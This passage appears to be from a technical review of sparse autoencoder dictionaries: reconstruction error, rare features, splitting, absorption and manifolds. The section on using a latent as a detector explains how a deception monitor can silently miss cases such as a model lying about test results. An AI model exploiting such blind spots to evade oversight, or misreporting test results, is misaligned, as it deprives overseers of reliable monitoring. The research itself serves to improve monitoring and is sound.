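The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also differed only modestly. A new dictionary trained on the linear error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary left 54% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The second dictionary's latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear error therefore has some sparse structure, since a sparse dictionary can explain 41% of it.

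A slower, more accurate method of choosing the active latents cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor choices by the encoder are probably not the main cause of that error. The outputs of dictionaries on the preceding attention and MLP components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help circuit tracing slightly by connecting part of an error node to latents elsewhere in the model.

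Very rare features matter most for safety, but none of these measurements can detect them, because most would not occur even once among 247,000 activations. The regression can only provide evidence that the error contains a tail of moderately rare features.

A low error would not prove that a dictionary had found most features either. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries explained 71% of the variance while recovering only 9% of the features. In the conference version, this result applies to three of the four types of dictionary, which recovered 7% to 9%. A few common features can account for most of the variance, so a dictionary can explain most of it without learning the rest of the features.

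### What the error does to the model's predictions

The best-known measurement of the damage from reconstruction error is still from 2024. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their largest dictionary's reconstruction, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This result covers only one dictionary and one layer, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

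Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error reduce the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, performance improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Because the nonlinear part also matters, explaining every missing feature would not be enough to recover the model's full performance.

However, the amount of unexplained variance does not determine how much the model's predictions suffer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 generally improved the model's predictions but barely changed the variance explained. Dictionaries at the third to fifth layers preserved the predictions much less well than those at the first two, although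 they still explained a substantial share of the variance.

The dictionary's position within a layer matters too, but the evidence conflicts on which position is worst. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that dictionaries on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, at roughly the same FVU, but He and colleagues found the worst results on attention outputs.

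A dictionary that explains less variance can even preserve the model's predictions better on average. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each layer's activation that a linear map can predict from an earlier layer, then trains dictionaries on the remainder. In Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained less of the original variance than ordinary ones but preserved the predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

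### Random errors of the same size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared dictionary errors with random ones by replacing activations in GPT-2 with either a dictionary's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shortening the original activations by the same amount as the reconstructions had almost no effect, so the reconstructions' shorter length didn't explain the difference. The result suggested that dictionaries systematically miss information that affects the model's predictions.

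The random errors were a weak baseline because a random direction in activation space is unlike the directions in which activations normally vary, and the model may be less sensitive to it. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison on about two million tokens with more realistic errors. One baseline was the difference between two real activations from other texts, scaled to the size of the reconstruction error. Another was the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled the same way.

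With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, the reconstructions did nearly the same damage as the realistic random errors, but how closely the two matched varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that the errors are not abnormally harmful, and ask why the layers differ.

This corrects the earlier result, but the error still matters. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of features, some added and some removed. So a reconstruction error does about as much damage as a random mixture of real features of the same size. This is expected if the dictionary is missing features that the model uses, though it does not rule out other kinds of structure.

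### Small on average, large on a few tokens

All these measurements are averages, so they can hide a complete failure on rare tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that every token contributes equally to the total variance. Suppose also that a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens and raises the loss there by 0.1 nats, but on 100 tokens in every million it captures none of the activation's difference from the mean and raises the loss by 8 nats.

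| Tokens | Number | Variance unexplained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 10% | 0.10 nats |
| Rare | 100 | 100% | 8 nats |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10.01% | 0.1008 nats |

On the rare tokens, the model assigns the right answer about one three-thousandth of its original probability. Yet the overall scores are almost the same as those of a dictionary that handles every token equally well. More test data would not help, because the failures would still not be visible in the average. McDougall and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on about 2.1 million tokens, which would already include about 200 such failures. Even the 99.9th percentile of the error would miss them, because they make up only one token in 10,000.

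Real errors are also uneven. In Gurnee's experiment, many reconstructions did about as much damage as random errors, but many others did far more. The tokens with the most extra damage looked rare, but he found no correlation between a token's frequency and the extra damage, so the context probably matters more than the word. In a more extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written in scrambled spelling, and error nodes made up nearly all of the graph on the scrambled words.

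### Dictionaries for a single subject

If part of the error comes from missing features, training a dictionary on one subject should reduce it, because features that are rare in general text become common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width.

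On medical text, the specialised dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance and preserved the model's predictions better. Their latents were also more specific, with some for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

The linear error shrank, which supports the view that some of it consists of missing features that a dictionary can learn if it sees them often enough. But specialisation did not remove the nonlinear error, whose FVU was higher than with Gemma Scope. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but they had no list of the features the model uses for medicine, so their results don't establish this.

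The improvement may not carry over to other settings. The tests covered only one subject, medicine, and one layer of two models from the same family. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the text was uniform in format as well as topic. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens available, which left little unseen text for testing. The dictionaries would probably do worse than Gemma Scope outside medicine, but this was not tested.

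The same approach could help with a known danger. For instance, a dictionary trained on text about making weapons should have more latents for that subject than a general dictionary. The approach would help less with a behaviour that nobody has anticipated, because someone has to choose the training text.

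## Concepts without a feature: London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Reconstruction error measures how much a dictionary misses, but not which concepts are missing. Researchers can find missing concepts by listing things the model demonstrably knows and looking for a latent for each. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and found gaps even in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

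### The completeness test

For each concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. They then had Claude explain what each of the five most active latents fires on. A person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one with "especially" Feynman barely passed.

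Claude can list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19, had a corresponding feature in the largest dictionary.

The true share could be higher, because a borough's latent could be active and still miss the top five. A latent can matter without being among the most active, as the California latent did in the Kobe Bryant example. The dictionary also covers only one layer, and a borough without a latent there might have one in another layer. The true share could also be lower, because a fairly broad latent can pass the test, as the Feynman example shows. The test involved no ablation, so passing it shows only that a latent responds to the concept.

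### Frequency and dictionary size

To find out which concepts have a feature, Templeton and colleagues looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts are rough, because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

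Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, with roughly the same threshold. For each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. (A latent counts as live if it fires at least once in ten million tokens.)

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | One over the number of live latents |
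|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. One would expect this if a dictionary with $N$ live latents represents the $N$ most common features and frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the most common feature firing on every token. The $N$th most common feature then occurs once in $N$ tokens.

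The count of live latents is least reliable for the largest dictionary, because a latent that fires once in 11.7 million tokens has about a 43% chance of counting as dead. It is also unclear which training data matters, because the dictionaries and Claude were trained on very similar mixtures of text. A rare concept may lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training data or because Claude never learned a distinct feature for it.

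A recent theory supports the idea that dictionaries learn common features first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set. They prove that a good enough dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, features are ordered by frequency, and $C$ is a constant. A feature is safe if its frequency is high compared with the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. The proof requires that the dictionary use the right number of active latents and that no feature always occur together with another, though a second theorem relaxes the latter condition for broad features and their subtypes.

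The guarantee is weak when the tail is heavy. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha > 1$, the sum is proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, so the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With an exponent of 1.2, a dictionary a million times wider has ten times as many guaranteed features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, and the threshold in Claude is also much more favourable.

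Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist. This is consistent with larger dictionaries keeping the common features and adding rarer ones. However, the experiment did not involve the token-by-token activations of a model that writes text.

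### The cost of a billion latents

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 85 times as many as Claude's largest dictionary has. If learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, then learning features that are 85 times rarer also takes 85 times as much training text. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it rises by a factor of about $85^2$, or 7,000.

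Size alone would make a billion latents a problem. Each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, both as long as the activation. Anthropic has not published that length for Claude, but for Gemma-2-2B it is 2,304, so a billion latents for a single layer would take 4.6 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the whole model has.

Training choices that reduce the average loss may also make rare features harder to learn. In Templeton and colleagues' scaling experiments, the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps. Each latent gets less data as the dictionary grows, although rarer features need more text to learn. This may be one reason the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65%.

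The extrapolation to a billion goes far beyond the data, which ends at about 12 million live latents. The rule also comes from concepts with one-word names. Nobody can count, by searching for a word, how often a model considers misleading a user, so it is hard to say how large a dictionary would need to be to represent that concept.

### The dark matter argument

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah argued that most features may be out of reach. The dictionary has latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah presumes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Claude also knows who Olah is, but the dictionaries are far from having a latent for him. There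 could be even more features for memorised passages, each of which might fire on almost nothing but its own passage.

Olah concludes that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough. He compares them to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but can study through its effects.

The weak step in this argument is inferring that a model has a feature for everything it knows about. A correct answer about a coffee shop shows that the information is somewhere in the model's weights, but not that the shop has its own direction in activation space. In toy models, the rarest features sometimes get no direction.

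Olah concedes that rarity makes features less important, but rare features are not rare in absolute terms once many people use a model. If a service processes a trillion tokens a day, a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would occur about a thousand times daily.

### Combinations of latents

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of more common features, like New York City in Templeton and colleagues' example. In principle, five yes-or-no properties, such as whether a borough lies north of the Thames, could distinguish London's 32 boroughs, since $2^5 = 32$. None of the five would pass the completeness test for any borough, so a dictionary could fail the test for all 32 and still reconstruct the activations well.

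If Claude works this way, the lack of features for 40% of boroughs may have little effect on the variance explained or on average behaviour. Explaining the model is harder, because twelve million live latents form about 72 trillion pairs, and explaining each latent on its own does not show what the model does when two of them occur together. Someone monitoring the model for a rare concept would have to know which combination of latents to look for.

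Representing a borough as a combination of features may also just move the rare feature to a later layer. To recall a fact specific to Lewisham, the model has to respond to the whole combination differently from its parts. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses narrow features to do this when it adds numbers, and a comparable feature for Lewisham would be as rare as mentions of Lewisham.

Researchers could test this by running Claude on the reconstruction and asking about the boroughs that have no latent. Correct answers would mean the dictionary retains the information in some other form. Wrong answers about those boroughs, but not about the others, would suggest the reconstruction lacks information about them.

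### Learning rare features faster

Olah left open whether a much more efficient kind of dictionary learning could reach rarer features. One source of inefficiency is that ordinary training corrects a latent's direction only when the latent is active. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the error $\delta$ in its direction shrinks as

$$\delta(t) = \delta(0)\, e^{-\eta p t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. A latent that fires a thousandth as often therefore takes a thousand times as long to learn.

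*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a training rule that divides out this factor. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this rule trains common and rare latents at the same rate. Their method, BeFOND, also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation. On artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of them better than the other methods they tested.

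The results on Gemma-2-2B are promising but less relevant to rare features. Vafaii and colleagues used 113 classification tasks and measured how well the best single latent identified the right class in each. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. After 50 million tokens, its accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.4% for Gemma Scope. Each BeFOND training step requires more computation, though, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in data.

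These tasks do not measure how many rare concepts have a latent. Faster learning also cannot make up for missing examples. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 0.6% chance of appearing in 6 million tokens, and would appear about eight times in 8 billion. A better training rule could help the dictionary learn more from those eight examples, but it would still need that much text, or text in which the concept is more common.

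### Choosing the text

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, select training text in which rare concepts are more common. To train a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder, they start with a small seed of text on a subject. A retrieval model converts the seed and the documents of a large corpus into vectors, then picks the documents most similar to the seed. They then continue training an existing general dictionary on these documents.

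One experiment expanded a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers into 13.9 million tokens of web text. Gemma-2B predicted physics text better with the specialised dictionary's reconstruction than with the reconstruction from a dictionary trained further on general text. The advantage extended to physics questions in a different format. Selecting documents by shared words worked less well, especially on the questions. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the questions.

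The specialised dictionary's latents also promoted more of the rare words in physics papers, many of which are physics terms. This is indirect evidence about concepts, because a latent can promote a word without representing its meaning.

In the 2025 conference version, Muhamed and colleagues put the cost of indexing the corpus at about $5, compared with about $200 for training a new dictionary for Gemma-2B. The same index can be used for any number of subjects.

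Muhamed and colleagues' best-known result comes from the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 8 million tokens, using five biographies as the seed, and specialised the dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The "worst group" in the table is the one the classifier gets wrong most often among male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

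| Dictionary | Accuracy on profession | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from those 4,096 | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Accuracy for the worst group rose by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced the gain to half a point. Gender is also a common concept in ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence about rare features. The comparison may also be uneven, because Muhamed and colleagues say they used labelled data to choose which latents to remove, but their first row matches the accuracy that Marks and colleagues obtained by choosing latents by hand. The cut-down dictionaries are better evidence, because in that case the general dictionary did lack latents, and specialised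 training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Retraining a whole dictionary on one subject can damage it for other uses. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) avoid this by leaving the original dictionary unchanged and training a second, small one to predict the original's reconstruction error on the chosen subject. They then add the two outputs. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the second dictionary had 1,024 latents, of which about five were active on each token.

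| Text | Variance explained by the original | With the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

On general text, the variance explained stayed at about 72% whichever of these dictionaries Koriagin and colleagues added, so a test on general text would not have revealed how badly the original dictionary handled Russian. Russian is widely used, but it was rare in the mostly English educational web pages on which they had trained the original. Some gaps in a dictionary therefore come from its own training text rather than from rarity in the model's training text.

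Such gaps can affect safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chats did. Chatbots routinely refuse requests, but web text contains few refusals.

### Searching without a subject

Someone has to choose the subject of a specialised dictionary before building it. Five biographies were enough seed data for a classifier of professions, and a few examples of a known attack might be enough for that attack. Muhamed and colleagues list this dependence on seed data as a limitation.

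Their second idea, a tilted loss, depends less on knowing the subject. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which common features dominate. The tilted loss gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary handles worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the tilt $t$ sets how strongly the worst examples count. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5:

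| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of the hard example in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 10 | 4.54 | over 99.9% |

Muhamed and colleagues tried this without choosing a subject, on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With a very large tilt, the dictionary reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error rose slightly. The dictionary had only 64 latents, so the result may not hold for dictionaries large enough to be useful. In their physics experiments, tilting also made latents fire more broadly. They think this helps detect rare concepts but makes it harder to control them precisely, because one latent then covers several things. The 12.5-point gain came from dictionaries trained without the tilt.

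Garbled text or an unusual file format could dominate a tilted loss as easily as a harmful request, so a large loss does not in itself indicate danger. Researchers would still have to work out what the resulting latents mean. The tilt also acts only on examples in the training text, so it cannot help with a trigger missing from that text.

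## Features that split or go silent as dictionaries grow

A wider dictionary adds latents for rarer concepts, but it also changes the latents for concepts that a smaller dictionary already had. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

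### What splitting does to an importance ranking

Suppose a San Francisco latent has an importance of 1, and 99 other latents have an importance of 0.2 each. If a wider dictionary splits the San Francisco latent into eleven latents that fire on separate tokens, with the same effect per firing as before, each of the eleven has an importance of about 0.09.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total importance | 20.8 | 20.8 |
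| Share held by the top latent | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Participation ratio | 87 | 107 |
| Latents above 0.15 | 100 | 99 |
| Latents above 0.05 | 100 | 110 |

The San Francisco latent falls from first place to the bottom of the list and the curve flattens, even though the model is the same. The number of important latents falls at one threshold and rises at the other.

If every latent splits into $s$ equal parts, the number of latents with importance above a threshold $\varepsilon$ changes from $N(\varepsilon)$ to $s\,N(s\varepsilon)$. When importance falls with rank as $1/i^a$, splitting multiplies the count by $s^{1-1/a}$. Elevenfold splitting would cut the count by more than half for $a = 0.75$, leave it unchanged for $a = 1$, and more than triple it for $a = 2$. This is one reason the counts on Gemma-2-2B are hard to interpret as a property of the model.

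Adding up the importance of all eleven latents before ranking would put San Francisco back in first place, but researchers would first have to work out which latents belong together.

### Latents with holes

Splitting produces narrow latents that are usually easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still seems to represent the whole concept, even though it no longer fires on some cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

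Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, demonstrated this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, directly on the model's activations, then looked for latents that made the same classification.

In one dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent fires on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it contributes about as much along the probe's direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When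 Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent that lies along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

The absorption rate is the fraction of the words the probe classifies correctly that are absorbed. A word counts as absorbed if none of the latents for its first letter fires, including any that the general latent has split into, and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents together take the general latent's place or where the general latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

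Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of dictionaries and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem, because the latents then tended to fire on words with other first letters.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only together with another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. Two latents can represent them with any amount of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

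$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

Here $w$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. On other words that start with S, the activation is $f_1$ and only the first latent fires. On "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, so the first latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the second with strength 1. The reconstruction is

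$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total strength is $2-\delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent does not activate on "short".

The proof allows $d_2$ to have a length greater than one. If all decoder directions must have length one, the total strength falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but remains. TopK dictionaries don't penalize total strength, but using one latent instead of two leaves room for another latent on the same token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those dictionaries too.

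In a toy model where the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was only partial. When the specific feature was present, the general latent usually fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it did not fire at all if the general feature was weaker than usual. A monitor that ignores weak firings would miss both cases.

### Using a latent as a detector

Suppose a company monitors its model with a latent for deception, chosen because the texts that activate it most strongly are all deceptive. If the dictionary also has a narrower latent for lying about test results, the general latent may never fire on such lies. Neither the top-activating texts nor a check that the monitor's alarms are correct would reveal this, because both cover only cases where the latent fires. To find what the monitor misses, the company would need labelled examples of many kinds of deception, including kinds it has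 not yet seen in use.

Widening the dictionary can increase absorption, because each new specific latent is another chance for it to happen. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption could also affect latents for bias and deception, but they tested only spelling, so the rate for those concepts is unknown.

With enough labelled examples, a linear probe may detect a concept better than a dictionary latent does. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) cites results from SAEBench, a set of tests for dictionaries, in which probes on the raw activations often matched or outperformed latents. A dictionary's advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

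Absorption also affects circuits and attempts to remove a behaviour. Ablating the general "starts with S" latent doesn't remove the model's knowledge that "short" starts with S. For absorbed words, importance that would have gone to the general latent goes to the specific latents, whose descriptions seldom mention the first letter.

Specific features can also disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite failure, in which apple, banana and pear share a single latent for fruit. Suppose $k$ related features are active, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $r$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while one shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $kr^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

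$$\lambda > \frac{r^2 k}{k-1}$$

On artificial data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. A dictionary with a strong sparsity penalty could therefore merge a rare harmful variant of a topic with the harmless variants.

### Whether a right set of features exists

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough dictionary might find a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that the usual kind of dictionary is neither complete nor atomic.

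Leask and colleagues test completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had it and now includes it twice. Cosine similarity predicts the result fairly well, so they used it to sort the latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these fires on "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

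The other 879 latents mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already had, using fewer active latents per token. Some resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents. For instance, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. It can also use nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one fires for a blue square. Training for sparsity favours the nine latents, although they add no information.

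To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. The second dictionary's 2,304 "meta-latents" explained 55% of the variance of those directions, with about four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

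This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that the latents are not features of the model. Almost half of the variance remains unexplained. The model may also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to the one for scientists, since Templeton and colleagues found that similar directions in Claude tend to represent related concepts. The experiment does not distinguish this possibility from a dictionary that has merged several features into one latent.

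Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed set, and enough combinations occur, that set is essentially unique. Any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. Their theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return when the dictionary is wide enough to hold both the broad concept and its subtypes.

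One set of tests on embedding models looked at prefixes, geography and biological species, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Some broad latents disappeared and then returned as the dictionaries grew, and both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. If the same happens in Claude, a single San Francisco latent might reappear in a larger dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, however, absorption, where a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one, got worse between 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

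### When common features use up the latents

Splitting could also stop a dictionary from learning rare features. Some features, called feature manifolds, have values that form a continuous shape, so there is no natural number of parts to split them into. For example, the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2.

Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle. Their loss kept falling up to dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. They call this tiling. To find out when tiling a common feature is worth more than learning a rare one, they treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ each time it occurs. The best dictionary minimises

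$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that different features are at right angles, which rules out absorption. If every feature is either present or absent, the solution is one latent for each of the $N$ most common features, as before.

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold with $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly but keeps falling. At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss by the same amount $\mu$ wherever it goes:

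$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If frequencies follow a power law $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then $n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$. Let $D$ be the rank of the last feature to receive a latent. Since $n_D \approx 1$, the others receive $n_i = (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and the total is

$$N = D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

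When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. $N$ is then proportional to $D$, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the sum approaches a constant, which gives

$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In this case, most new latents go to features the dictionary already has. The table shows the result for $\beta = 0.05$, roughly the value Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

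| $\alpha$ | Growth in features found when the dictionary grows 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92-fold |
| 0.34 | 37-fold |
| 0.5 | 25-fold |
| 0.7 | 17-fold |

A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common feature was a manifold, and all others were either present or absent. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. Setting $\beta = 0.05$ gives about this result. The 97-millionth latent on the manifold then reduces the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ per occurrence of the manifold, and the feature ranked 3 million occurs about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ times as often as the manifold, so adding a latent for either reduces the loss by about the same amount.

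### Whether real dictionaries do this

Michaud and colleagues do not settle the question, because neither exponent is known. They suggest that $\alpha$ may be about 0.5 to 0.7, based on firing-rate exponents of 0.57 and 0.74 in Gemma Scope. But the exponent in their model is $1+\alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, and tiling would then not slow the discovery of features. The measurements are not good evidence for that conclusion either, because tiling turns a common feature into many latents that each fire less often, which can itself flatten the firing-rate curve.

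The frequency threshold for concepts in Claude fits what we would expect both with and without tiling. If tiling dominates, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. For small $\beta$, this is almost the same as the $1/N$ expected from Zipf's law without tiling.

The best reason to think that manifolds in real models use up few latents is another experiment on artificial data. The points on the circle and the hollow spheres all had the same length, but features in real models also vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, the number needed because latents cannot be negative. Manifolds in real models may behave the same way.

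Real dictionaries also show little sign of extreme tiling. Latents packed closely along one shape should have nearly identical decoder directions, but few latents in Gemma Scope do. In one dictionary with 262,144 latents, a small group had neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but these neighbours were all dead. This test works better for circles than for shapes with more dimensions. For example, a thousand latents scattered over a sphere in seven dimensions would typically have a nearest neighbour at a similarity of only about 0.9. In an image-recognition model, many more latents had very close neighbours, although some may be duplicates.

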